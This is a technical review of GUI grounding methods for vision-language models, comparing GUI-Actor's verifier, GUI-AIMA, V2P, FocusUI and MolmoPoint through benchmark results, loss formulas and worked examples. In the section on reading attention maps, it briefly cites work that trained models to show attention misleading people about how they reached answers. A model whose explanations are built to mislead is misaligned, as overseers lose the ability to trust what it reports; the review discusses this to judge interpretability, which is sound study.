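Most of the verifier's gain for the 7B model on ScreenSpot-Pro comes from text targets, where accuracy rises from 55.8% to 60.7%. On icons, the hardest targets for GUI-Actor, it rises only from 16.4% to 17.6%. Accuracy rises by about eight points in computer-aided design, office programs and operating systems, but does not change in development tools or scientific programs. With the 7B model built on Qwen2.5-VL, the verifier lowers accuracy on scientific programs from 50.8% to 47.2%, so it must sometimes replace a correct click with a wrong one.

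The team also tested the verifier with Aguvis-7B, which had to run 21 times per instruction to supply candidates, once without randomness and 20 times with random sampling. GUI-Actor needs one run, and Qianhui Wu and colleagues estimate that it uses about 5% of Aguvis's computation. That figure is one divided by 21, so it leaves out the verifier, which may have to run 20 times or more for either model. GUI-Actor proposes candidates with much less computation, but the reduction for the whole system is smaller.

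The verifier raised Aguvis's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 21.9% to 30.6%, a larger gain than GUI-Actor-7B's. This is surprising if repeated samples from a coordinate model are nearly identical, because the verifier can only help when the candidates differ. One possible reason is that this test used 20 random samples instead of three. The test also seems to have used the published Aguvis-7B rather than the retrained models from the Hit@3 test. Its starting scores match the published model's on ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2, though they differ by a point on ScreenSpot-Pro.

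### What the gain says about the map's ranking

A verifier can improve the result only when the map proposes the right place but doesn't rank it first. When one of the fully trained 7B model's top three candidates is correct, the top candidate is correct about 90% of the time (40.7 out of 45.4). The larger problem is that none of the three is correct for 55% of the instructions, which reordering them cannot fix. Even with a longer list of candidates, accuracy with the verifier reaches only 44.2%.

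The frozen model ranks its candidates less well. The same calculation gives 71%, and its accuracy with the verifier is 3.5 points higher than its Hit@3. The verifier must therefore have found correct clicks in the map that the map's own ranking left out of the top three. Some may have come from lower-ranked regions, and others may have been individual patch centres inside a region whose average point missed the target.

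However, the gain reflects the verifier's own training as well as GUI-Actor's ranking errors. UI-TARS-2B scores 27.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it writes coordinates itself, nearly five points more than the frozen 7B GUI-Actor without the verifier. The verifier starts from a version of UI-TARS-2B and is trained further, including on Windows screens, which GUI-Actor's training lacked. Adding this second, specially trained model contributes 12.9 of the combined system's 35.8 points, which weakens the case that a small action head on a frozen backbone can rival earlier leading models.

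Better base models have not removed the need to choose among candidates. Wang, Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro with two ways of zooming in on the target. One was correct for 59.6% of the instructions and the other for 63.5%, but at least one was correct for 68.9%. A perfect choice between them would add 5.4 points to the better method's score.

A verifier may do this job better if its training includes the grounding model's own mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues trained one model both to propose click points and to rank them, so the ranking task became harder as the proposals improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, before training, at least one of the model's five candidates was correct 11.9 percentage points more often than its top choice was. Joint training reduced this gap to 3.4 percentage points, but ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it to 5.0, so the joint method accounts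 for only part of the improvement.

### When the click leaves the peak

With the verifier on, GUI-Actor can click somewhere other than the peak of its map. The accuracy gains give a minimum for how often the verifier changes the click. On ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 instructions, it changed at least 12.9% of the frozen 7B model's clicks, or about 204, and at least about 55 of the fully trained model's. The true numbers are probably higher, because replacing one wrong click with another does not affect accuracy, and replacing a correct click with a wrong one lowers it.

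The map now supplies a shortlist of points, which still limits where the software can click, but the verifier's scores determine which point it chooses. Those scores come from another large neural network, without an explanation. If GUI-Actor's map peaks on "Save" but the verifier scores "Save as" higher, a user who looks at the heat map will see "Save" highlighted most strongly even though the software clicks "Save as". Showing the verifier's scores as well would explain the switch, but not why "Save as" scored higher.

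## GUI-AIMA: training the model's own attention to point

GUI-Actor needs an action head because a pretrained backbone has no output that selects a patch. But the backbone already computes attention from the instruction to every patch, and this attention tends to favour the right place. Each layer has many attention heads (unrelated to GUI-Actor's action head), which compute attention in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a few of these heads consistently pick out the part of an image that a phrase describes. In *Attention-Driven GUI Grounding*, Xu, Chen and colleagues used a pretrained model's attention to locate click targets without further training, although *Trifuse* (2026) describes such methods as unreliable on screenshots.

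In *GUI‑AIMA*, Shijie Zhou and colleagues at the University at Buffalo and Adobe Research fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B so that its native attention weights match the labelled boxes. They take the click from those weights, without adding a scoring module.

Supervised attention is older than GUI agents. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained the last-layer attention heads of a text model to favour the words that people had marked as explanations. That model still made its prediction separately, whereas GUI-AIMA uses the attention weights as its prediction.

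### The ANCHOR token

The plain version of the idea averages the attention maps of all the words in the instruction. But some words, such as "the" in "open the settings menu", give little information about where to click, and finding a good weight for every word in every head is impractical. Training the words' own attention could also damage what the model has already learned.

Zhou and colleagues therefore place a new token, ANCHOR, after the screenshot and the instruction, so that it can receive information from both. Each head spreads ANCHOR's attention over words as well as patches, so the patch weights in one head add up to less than one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 576 maps. GUI-AIMA combines them in a weighted sum:

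$$\hat{a}_i = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, A^{l,h}_i$$

Here $A^{l,h}_i$ is ANCHOR's attention to patch $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and the head weights $w_{l,h}$ are positive and sum to one. (The published formula also divides by the number of heads, which scales every patch equally.)

Besides lacking GUI-Actor's module, GUI-AIMA compares the query with the patches differently. GUI-Actor compares one query with the patches once, whereas GUI-AIMA makes the comparison in every layer, using a query that changes as ANCHOR gathers information and taking each patch's position into account.

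### Choosing which heads count

Many attention heads are unrelated to finding a target. GUI-AIMA gives more weight to heads in which the instruction attends strongly to the image, but it measures this with only one token, the visual-sink query token.

To find it, the software compares the hidden state $H_t$ of each instruction token $t$ with the hidden state $H_i$ of each patch, using cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. It adds up the results over all patches and layers:

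$$c_t = \sum_l \sum_i \cos\big(H^l_t, H^l_i\big)$$

The token with the highest total, $s$, then sets the head weights through its own attention to the patches:

$$m_{l,h} = \sum_i A^{l,h}_{s,i}, \qquad w_{l,h} = \frac{e^{m_{l,h}}}{\sum_{l',h'} e^{m_{l',h'}}}$$

The chosen sink token need not be the most meaningful word. In "open settings", it could be "open". Zhou and colleagues use it as a proxy for the interaction between text and image. They prefer it to ANCHOR, which starts from random values and so is unreliable early in training. In the trained model, the sink token's head weights are closer to ANCHOR's than any other word's are.

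The score $m_{l,h}$ measures how much a head attends to the image, regardless of where. This is a weakness because *SAGE* (2026) shows that some patches absorb attention whatever the prompt. A head that always attends to such a patch would get a high weight. *Gaze Heads* (2026) instead favours heads whose attention moves when the question changes, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) builds eight variants of a scoring formula from choices made in earlier work.

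### An example with two heads

Suppose a model has only two heads and the screen has three patches. The sink token puts 0.8 of its attention on the patches in head A and 0.2 in head B. Since $e^{0.8} = 2.23$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, the head weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR's attention, head A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| ANCHOR's attention, head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
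| Sum with equal weights | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Sum with weights 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Weighted sum, rescaled to total one | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

With equal weights patch 3 wins, and with the sink token's weights patch 2 does.

However, no head can have more than $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of another, because one token's attention to the patches lies between 0 and 1. If head B put 0.60 on patch 3 instead of 0.35, patch 3 would score highest despite head B's lower weight. Even without the weighting, heads in which ANCHOR attends mostly to words have less influence because they add little to any patch's score.

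### Labels that favour the centre

GUI-Actor gives every patch that touches the target box the same label. GUI-AIMA grades the labels:

$$p_i = \text{IoU}(i, \text{box}) \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_i;\, \mu_{\text{box}}, \Sigma)$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the patch and the box share, divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function that peaks at the centre of the box, $\mu_{\text{box}}$, and falls as the patch's centre, $\mu_i$, gets further away. $\Sigma$ sets the Gaussian's width.

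For example, a 16-by-16-pixel icon might have 12 of its columns in one patch and four in the next. The first patch contains 192 of the icon's pixels and has an IoU of 0.23, while the second contains 64 and has an IoU of 0.07. GUI-Actor would label the two patches equally, but GUI-AIMA's IoU term gives the first more than three times the weight of the second. The Gaussian widens the gap because the first patch's centre is nearer the icon's centre.

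### What each part adds

Zhou and colleagues tested GUI-AIMA's parts by training several versions, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the same 45,000 examples. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Version | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | 87.4 | 36.0 |
| Plain attention, all words and heads equal | 86.9 | 37.5 |
| ANCHOR, equal head weights | 88.9 | 40.2 |
| ANCHOR, heads weighted by all words | 88.4 | 37.6 |
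| ANCHOR, heads weighted by ANCHOR itself | 87.8 | 40.7 |
| ANCHOR, heads weighted by three sink tokens | 85.0 | 40.7 |
| ANCHOR, heads weighted by one sink token | 89.4 | 42.1 |
| One sink token and graded labels | 89.5 | 43.4 |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the complete method scores 43.39% and plain attention grounding scores 37.51%. ANCHOR accounts for 2.7 points of the 5.9-point difference, head weighting for 1.9 and the graded labels for 1.3. The last two gains amount to 30 and 20 targets out of 1,581, which are small enough that they could change with another training run.

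Weighting heads by all the words does worse than not weighting them at all. The paper attributes this to words that have little to do with the image, but another possible cause is that the formula adds up attention over the chosen words without dividing by their number, so more words make the weights more unequal. If ten words put an average of 0.8 of their attention on the image in one head and 0.2 in another, the totals are 8 and 2, and the first head gets about 400 times the weight of the second. With one word, the ratio would be 1.8. Using all the words therefore changes both which words set the weights and how unequal the weights are.

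In a second set of tests, on about 85,000 screenshots, the complete method scored 49.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and a version with equal head weights scored 45.2%. When the team blocked training from adjusting the weights through the sink token's attention, the score was 45.7%. So the weighting formula helps little by finding heads that already point well. Most of its benefit appears when training can also change how strongly the sink token attends to the image in each head.

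In the same tests, GUI-Actor scored 37.6% with its usual labels and 42.8% with graded ones. With the same labels and screenshots, GUI-AIMA was seven points ahead. Kim, Chen and colleagues, in *Look Where You're Told*, later retrained both methods at Amazon with the same data recipe and found that GUI-AIMA led by 7.1 points for three-billion-parameter models, but by only 2.7 for smaller ones. GUI-Actor's new action head probably needs more data than either team gave it, so these results are evidence for native attention mainly when training data is limited.

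How much the method helps also depends on the backbone. With the same 45,000 examples, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 16.1% to 43.4%, but raised that of InternVL3.5-4B, a model that cuts images into tiles, only from 18.1% to 19.9%.

### Data, results and the second pass

The team trained all of the final GUI-AIMA-3B's weights in one pass through 509,000 instructions on about 101,000 screenshots, roughly a tenth as many screenshots as were used for GUI-Actor. About half of the instructions come from GroundCUA, a dataset for desktop software. A "lite" version omits these instructions and uses about 85,000 screenshots.

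The paper's headline result of 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro uses a zoom step. The model first predicts a position on the whole screenshot. The software then cuts out a 616-pixel crop around it, doubles its size and runs the same model again. Each patch in the second pass covers 14 by 14 pixels of the original crop instead of 28 by 28, which helps with small, closely packed icons, such as the brush in the toolbar of the image editor GIMP.

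| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, one pass | With zoom | OSWorld-G, one pass | With zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-AIMA-3B-lite | 49.8 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 63.8 |
| GUI-AIMA-3B | 53.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 68.1 |

(The OSWorld-G figures use a version with refined instructions.)

Zooming therefore contributes 7.7 of the 61.5 points. GUI-Actor-3B's 42.2% came from a single pass, so the fair comparison is with GUI-AIMA's single-pass score of 53.8%, or 49.8% without the extra desktop data. The 53.8% is also four points above the 49.8% scored by GroundNext-3B, a good coordinate model of the same size that also learned from GroundCUA, though the two models' training methods differ.

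Part of the zoom step's benefit comes from removing distractions. Cropping without enlargement fixed 57 near misses (about 19%), and cropping with twofold enlargement roughly halved their number. But the second pass can also turn a correct click into a miss. The paper reports 215 clicks corrected and 33 lost. This net gain of 182 targets, or 11.5 points, is larger than the 7.7-point rise in the main results, probably because the count comes from a different version of the model.

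Two passes took about 1.02 seconds per screenshot in the team's tests, less than the 1.14 seconds for writing coordinates once. Fast attention software normally discards the attention weights, so GUI-AIMA recomputes them for the few tokens it needs. This raises memory use from 8.4 to 10.7 gigabytes.

Larger models have since passed 61.5%. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reaches 68.7% with Qwen3-VL, using the model's attention to select crops. On all three backbones tested, selecting crops through attention worked better than having the model write their coordinates.

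### Both computation and readout

Unlike GUI-Actor's final attention weights, GUI-AIMA's are used both inside the model and to choose the click. Inside the model, they mix information between tokens as ordinary attention does, so if a head in layer 20 puts much of its weight on a gear icon, information from that patch enters ANCHOR's hidden state and affects its queries from layer 21 onwards. The attention map is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than a picture drawn by a separate module, because it shows weights that the network used in its own processing.

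GUI-AIMA's combined map also has an advantage over attention maps from coordinate models because it determines where the model clicks. In coordinate models, attention to the target may have little to do with the answer. *Decoupling What from Where* (2026) compared small coordinate models and found that a baseline put as much attention near the target as a better model did, but clicked far less accurately.

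But no layer of the network computes or receives the combined map, because each head mixes information separately. In the two-head example, the heads favour different patches, but the map shows only a moderate preference for patch 2. Attention weights also don't show what each patch contributes, since a patch with a high weight may pass on a vector that hardly changes ANCHOR's hidden state. The mixing in the last layer can't affect the click, because ANCHOR doesn't attend to the patches again after it.

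The map also covers only the attention from the final token, ANCHOR, to the image. The instruction's words come after the screenshot too, so their tokens can gather information from the patches before ANCHOR does. If the token for "settings" already encodes the gear icon's position, ANCHOR may get that position from the token and then attend to the right patch. The map would look the same as if ANCHOR had located the icon directly from the patches.

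Zhou and colleagues tested the head weights by keeping only some heads at test time. Keeping the top 30% by weight gave 53.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost the full score, while keeping the bottom 30% gave 38.1%. This suggests that heads with higher weights point more accurately. But the test appears to drop heads only from the weighted sum, so they still run in the network, and the result does not show which heads the model needs to find the target.

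Before training, the attention weights served the model's other processing, so their agreement with the target revealed something about the model. After supervised training, they agree with it because training rewarded them for doing so. Zhou and colleagues introduced the ANCHOR token partly to keep supervision away from the instruction's own words, but the test with blocked weights shows that much of the gain also depends on changing the sink token's attention.

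Earlier work on text gives reason for caution about what attention maps explain. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people preferred trained attention maps in 34.7% of comparisons and untrained ones in 18.0%, with the rest tied. Yet the trained weights were worse than chance at identifying the word that most influenced the model's output. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to have attention that misled people about how the models reached their answers. In both papers, the attention weights fed a separate prediction, so the map could differ from what determined the output. GUI-AIMA takes the click position directly from the attention, so its map does show where the model clicks, though it may not reveal the reasons for that choice.

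Kim and colleagues similarly object that box supervision can teach a model to attend to the right place because of a superficial cue. They add a training task in which a small language model must reconstruct the instruction from the attended patches. A second loss requires the reconstructed instruction to produce the same attention map, and a third pushes the map towards a chosen level of concentration. With all three, GUI-AIMA-3B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, with zoom, rose from 55.2% to 57.1%.

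The attention maps changed more than the clicks did. In the ScreenSpot-Pro analysis, the average region mass on the target rose by about a third, from 12.8% to 17.3%. Some of that increase may reflect a closer match between instruction and target, but the third loss directly rewards concentrated maps, regardless of which cue the model used to find the location.

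## V2P and FocusUI: reshaping the map through labels and pruning

V2P (Valley-to-Peak) keeps GUI-Actor's architecture but trains the attention map differently, penalising attention outside the target and moving the peak to the target's centre. *FocusUI* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps GUI-Actor's labels but discards much of the screenshot before the action head scores the rest. Both methods can raise accuracy, and both affect what a person can infer from the heat map.

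### Two faults in GUI-Actor's maps

*V2P* identifies two faults in the heat maps of attention-based models. In background distraction, patches outside the target's box, including those on other buttons, get high values, which weakens the peak on the target or moves it elsewhere. In centre-edge confusion, the map covers the target evenly or drifts towards its edge, so the click can miss, especially when the target is small.

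V2P attributes the first fault to a loss that rewards attention on the target without penalising attention elsewhere. This is overstated, because GUI-Actor's loss already lowers the score of every background patch, though perhaps too weakly. V2P attributes the second fault to GUI-Actor's equal labels, which do treat the centre and edge of a button alike.

To find out which fault caused more errors, the team examined 182 ScreenSpot-Pro instructions that V2P-7B got right and GUI-Actor-7B got wrong. It attributed 92 of the misses (50.5%) to background distraction, 65 (35.7%) to centre-edge confusion and 25 to neither.

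These shares apply only to a sample of misses that V2P fixed, which covers about a fifth of the roughly 876 targets (out of 1,581) that GUI-Actor-7B misses. The sample therefore favours the faults that V2P was designed to fix. V2P hits only about 125 more targets than GUI-Actor overall, so if it fixed 182, it must also have missed about 57 that GUI-Actor hit.

*BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to trace errors on ScreenSpot-Pro and divides them similarly. It attributes imprecise clicks to high image resolution, and confusion between elements to complex interfaces.

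### A penalty for attention outside the target

V2P adds a suppression loss to GUI-Actor's training. Let $G$ be the set of patches that do not touch the target box, and $a_k$ the value of the target patch. The loss is

$$L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \in G} |w_i|\, a_i, \qquad |w_i| = a_k a_i$$

The weight $|w_i|$ is the rate at which the target's value falls when the score of background patch $i$ rises. (The published loss omits the absolute value. Since $w_i$ is negative, that version would reward background attention, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Substituting the weight gives

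$$L_{\text{sup}} = a_k \sum_{i \in G} a_i^2$$

Because of the square, the loss mainly penalizes rival peaks. If the target patch has a value of 0.5 and a single wrong patch has 0.2, the loss is 0.02. If the same 0.2 is spread evenly over 20 wrong patches, the loss is only 0.001.

The factor $a_k$ can make the penalty for a confident mistake smaller than for a milder one. With 0.9 on a wrong patch and 0.01 on the target, the loss is about 0.008, less than half the penalty for the milder mistake. V2P also keeps the KL loss, which penalizes the confident mistake because it becomes large when the target's value is close to zero.

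### A label that peaks at the centre

V2P also replaces the equal labels with a Gaussian centred on the target, which the team calls Fitts-Gaussian peak modelling. Under Fitts' law, people take longer to reach a target that is farther away or narrower. The V2P paper cites the law for a related idea, that people's clicks cluster round the centre of an element and thin out towards its edges. In *GUI-G2*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in AITW, a data set of recorded phone use, and used it to justify rewarding a model more for predictions nearer the centre.

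A click near the edge of a button works as well as one in the middle, but aiming for the centre leaves the most room for error. That is a better reason for a model to aim for the centre than hand unsteadiness, which doesn't affect it.

The label for patch $i$ is the part of the Gaussian that falls on the patch's area, $R_i$:

$$y_i = \Pr(z \in R_i) \ \text{ for } z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \sigma_x = \frac{W}{f}, \quad \sigma_y = \frac{H}{f}$$

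Here $z$ is a random point drawn from the Gaussian, $\mu$ is the centre of the box, $W$ and $H$ are its width and height, and $\Sigma$ contains the squares of $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the Gaussian's spread in each direction. Larger elements therefore get broader peaks. The setting $f$ controls how tightly the label is concentrated around the centre. Training divides the labels by their sum and uses the same KL loss as GUI-Actor.

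The table compares the target values across a button 168 pixels wide and 28 high, which exactly fills six patches in a row. The values are rescaled to sum to one over the button.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labels (GUI-Actor) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian, $f = 6$ | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian, $f = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

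With $f = 6$, the label has the sharp central peak that the paper describes. But the team got its best ScreenSpot-Pro result with $f = 1$, which makes the label almost flat across the button. Taken literally, the formula at that setting also puts only about 15% of the Gaussian on the button and the rest around it, which would conflict with the suppression loss. Cutting the Gaussian off at the button's edges would avoid that conflict but leave the label nearly flat inside them.

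The paper describes this setting inconsistently. According to the text, larger values make the Gaussian broader, but in the formula they make it narrower. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell when the team raised the setting above 1, so the test supports sharper labels if the text is correct and broader labels if the formula is.

Even a broad Gaussian makes some difference for small icons. GUI-Actor labels both patches equally for the earlier 16-pixel icon, which has 12 columns in one patch and four in the next. The Gaussian splits the weight 0.58 to 0.42 with $f = 1$ and 0.93 to 0.07 with $f = 6$, so the map gives more weight to the patch that contains most of the icon.

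### What V2P gains

The V2P team built its models on the same backbones as GUI-Actor and reports using the same training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. UI-Vision tests grounding on desktop software, and UI-I2E and MMBench-GUI L2 are also grounding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GUI-Actor-3B | V2P-3B | GUI-Actor-7B | V2P-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
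| ScreenSpot-Pro | 42.2 | 48.5 | 44.6 | 52.5 |
| OSWorld-G | 45.9 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| UI-Vision | 21.9 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| UI-I2E | 63.7 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 73.5 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.9 |

The gains on ScreenSpot-Pro are 6.3 and 7.9 points. Some smaller leads are less certain. Ouyang and colleagues report 50.5% for GUI-Actor-3B on OSWorld-G, which would put it ahead of V2P-3B.

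V2P's 7B model scores 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its score falls to 47.5% without the Gaussian label, and to 44.3% when the suppression loss is also removed. That is almost exactly GUI-Actor's published score, so differences in data or training settings probably explain little of V2P's improvement. The paper does not report results with the Gaussian label alone, so it is unclear how much the suppression loss adds to it.

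A result from GUI-AIMA also supports V2P's label. When GUI-AIMA gave GUI-Actor labels graded towards the centre, GUI-Actor's score rose by 5.2 points, close to the 5.0 points that V2P's label contributes.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, V2P raises accuracy by 6.3 points on both the smallest and the largest elements, although the paper presents it as especially good on tiny targets. Accuracy rises from 17.5% to 23.8% on elements no larger than one 28-by-28-pixel patch, and from 60.3% to 66.6% on the largest elements. Small targets improve more only in relative terms, and V2P still misses about three quarters of them. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy on small elements rises from 50% to 60%, but that benchmark consists mostly of large elements, and the difference could be a single extra hit among ten.

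The team also tracked accuracy during training. V2P-7B improved on both ScreenSpot benchmarks. Aguvis-7B, which writes coordinates, improved on ScreenSpot-v2 but got worse on ScreenSpot-Pro after the first fifth of training. This may help explain why the Aguvis model that GUI-Actor's team retrained scored below the published one.

### FocusUI: discard patches before scoring them

Most patches in a screenshot are irrelevant to the instruction. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor processes an average of 5,801 patches for an instruction of about five tokens. FocusUI adds a small network, the saliency scorer, that selects which patches the language model receives.

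The scorer compares each patch vector from the vision encoder with the vector of every token in the instruction and averages the similarities. Its training labels combine two scores:

$$S_i = 0.8\, S^{\text{box}}_i + 0.2\, S^{\text{graph}}_i$$

The box score is the fraction of the patch that the target covers. The graph score ignores the instruction and is lower for plain background. To compute it, the software joins neighbouring patches that look nearly identical into regions. Each patch in a region of $n$ patches scores $1/\max(1, \ln(n+1))$. A patch unlike its neighbours scores 1, while one in a blank area of 1,000 patches scores about 0.14.

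FocusUI then keeps a chosen share of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring. Deleting the others leaves gaps in the sequence of positions, which harms grounding, so FocusUI uses a method called PosPad. It replaces each unbroken run of discarded patches, read row by row, with one marker that takes the position of the last patch in the run. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model and half the patches kept, PosPad scored 42.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 29.2% for plain deletion.

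The same test suggests that removing blank areas matters a lot. A scorer trained only on the graph score, which contains no information about the instruction, reached 41.1%, while one trained only on the box score reached 39.8%.

After pruning, the language model processes the shortened sequence, and a GUI-Actor-style action head produces a distribution over the remaining patches. The table shows FocusUI-7B's results on ScreenSpot-Pro.

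| Patches kept | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per screenshot | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48.3 | 1.75 | 21.0 |
| 70% | 47.7 | 1.67 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 46.5 | 1.49 | 17.9 |
| 30% | 45.1 | 1.22 | 17.4 |

(The patch counts that the paper lists for the 70% and 30% rows correspond to 75% and 25%.)

The 3B model scores 43.8% with all its patches, 42.3% with half of them and 36.6% with a tenth. A 2B model built on Qwen3-VL scores slightly higher with half its patches (40.4%) than with all of them (39.8%), but drops to 38.5% with 30% of them.

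FocusUI-7B's headline 3.7-point lead over GUI-Actor-7B comes from the version that keeps every patch, so pruning cannot be the cause. Ouyang and colleagues cleaned the training data, removing 22.9% of the labelled elements because their boxes poorly matched those from an automatic detector. They also trained the model with a randomly varying share of patches. Either change could have contributed to the lead. Pruning mainly saves time and memory, and it modestly reduces accuracy.

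### What a missing patch means

A patch that FocusUI discards cannot appear in the final map. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 7B model's scorer retains 97% of the target area when it keeps half the patches, 84% when it keeps a quarter and 60% when it keeps a tenth. If it discards the whole target, the action head still distributes a total weight of one over the remaining patches, and the resulting peak may look as clean as any other.

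An empty area in the map can therefore mean either that the action head gave those patches low values or that it never scored them. Ouyang and colleagues black out the discarded patches in their illustrations, which removes this ambiguity. A blacked-out patch may still have influenced the click. The vision encoder processes the whole screenshot before the scorer discards anything, so the vectors of the remaining patches can already contain information from the discarded ones.

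### Reading a tidy map

V2P's training directly rewards attention maps with a compact peak in the middle of the correct button, whatever cue led the model there. Such a map looks more convincing than a blurred one with several highlights, but its tidiness is only evidence that the training worked, not of why the model chose that button.

V2P reports failures in which the model confidently highlights an element that is related in meaning to the target but has a different function. In other failures, all the attention falls on a region unrelated to the target.

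Suppressing rival peaks may also remove useful information. A second highlight in GUI-Actor's map shows a user another candidate. V2P's loss penalises that highlight even if clicking there would work, as with the "shopping cart" text. V2P interprets a scattered map as a sign of low confidence, but training against scatter could make scattered maps rarer for wrong clicks as well as right ones.

The paper's title describes the method as "visual attention calibration", which here means reshaping attention to fall on the target's centre. V2P's losses do not train for calibration in the statistical sense. A sharper peak raises the confidence score whether or not the click is correct.

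## MolmoPoint: patch selection and text coordinates compared on the same data

MolmoPoint, which Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2026, allows a fairer comparison between patch scoring and text coordinates because they fine-tuned a good coordinate model, their baseline, on the same screenshots. In earlier comparisons, most of the models learned from different data, Wang and Huang tested one small model, and the retrained coordinate model in GUI-Actor's ablation did surprisingly badly. MolmoPoint also addresses two problems in GUI-Actor's design, whose patches are too coarse for small targets and whose softmax always selects a patch, even when none fits.

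### Three tokens for one click

MolmoPoint's predecessor, Molmo2, writes the coordinates of each point as eight text tokens (six digits and two spaces). MolmoPoint instead uses three special tokens, PATCH, SUBPATCH and LOCATION, which narrow the position in stages.

When the model produces PATCH, it computes a query from that token's hidden state, $h$, and a key from the hidden state of each image patch, $h_i$:

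$$q = W_q\,\text{Norm}(h), \qquad k_i = W_k\,\text{Norm}(h_i), \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard range, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $M$ is the length of the query and keys, which Clark and colleagues set to 512. As in GUI-Actor, softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution over the patches, but MolmoPoint computes the keys from the patches' hidden states in the language model instead of from the vision encoder's output. The patches have already exchanged information in the language model, so MolmoPoint doesn't need GUI-Actor's self-attention layer.

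The keys still contain nothing about the instruction. MolmoPoint shares the training format described in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the image comes first and its annotations follow as separate branches that the image patches cannot attend to. So, as in GUI-Actor, the query has to contain everything the instruction contributes.

The loss for this step is cross-entropy with a single correct patch:

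$$L = -\log a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the patch distribution's value at the patch that contains the labelled point. GUI-Actor's labels cover every patch on the target, so MolmoPoint is a step back in this respect. In the earlier strip of six patches, two patches lie on the target and each has a value of 0.42. GUI-Actor's loss there is about 0.17. MolmoPoint's is 0.87, and training lowers the score of the second target patch even though a click there would work.

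In *PointRL*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) object to single-point labels for this reason. They keep text coordinates and train the model by reinforcement learning, giving full localisation credit for any point inside the target. With 1,647 training examples, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on PointArena, a general pointing benchmark, from 56.1% to 65.6%. A developer can therefore fix the labelling problem without changing how the model writes positions.

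At test time, MolmoPoint selects the patch with the highest score. It adds that patch's vector to the PATCH token when feeding the token back in, so the next hidden state can reflect the choice. For SUBPATCH, it compares a new query with the vision encoder's features for the four 14-by-14-pixel squares inside the patch and selects one. For LOCATION, it uses one linear layer to choose among nine cells in that square, each about 4.7 pixels wide.

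Suppose the instruction is "close this tab" and the close button is 8 pixels wide, with its centre 304 pixels from the left and 148 from the top.

1. PATCH selects the patch that spans pixels 280–308 across and 140–168 down.
2. SUBPATCH selects the top right square, which spans 294–308 across and 140–154 down.
3. LOCATION selects the right-hand cell in the middle row, and the software clicks its centre, about 306 across and 147 down.

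The click lands on the button. If GUI-Actor put all its weight on the same patch, it would click the patch's centre, at 294 and 154, and miss. With the right choice at every step, MolmoPoint always hits a target at least 4.7 pixels wide. When GUI-Actor selects a single patch, its possible clicks are 28 pixels apart, so only a target at least 28 pixels wide is sure to contain one. The limit drops to 14 pixels if its map weights every patch on the target equally, because the click can then fall on a border between patches. (GUI-JEV, another patch-scoring model, uses an offset step for the same purpose.)

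However, the later tokens cannot correct a wrong choice of patch. With SUBPATCH, the model can only choose among the squares inside the chosen patch, and during training it always receives the correct patch before it makes that choice.

Clark and colleagues point out that the cells stay the same size however large the image is, but that size is in pixels of the resized image. Molmo2 covers an image with overlapping square crops, up to 24 of them at test time, and shrinks any image that needs more. If the software halves a screenshot, each cell covers more than nine pixels of the original.

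The cells are also no finer than text coordinates on ordinary screens. Three digits per coordinate divide each axis into 1,000 steps, or 1.9 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Text becomes the coarser format only above a width of about 4,700 pixels. So if MolmoPoint clicks more accurately, it must be selecting better locations.

### An option to stop

Suppose three patches score −1, −2 and −2 because none of them matches the instruction. Softmax turns these scores into 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which looks like a fairly clear preference for the first.

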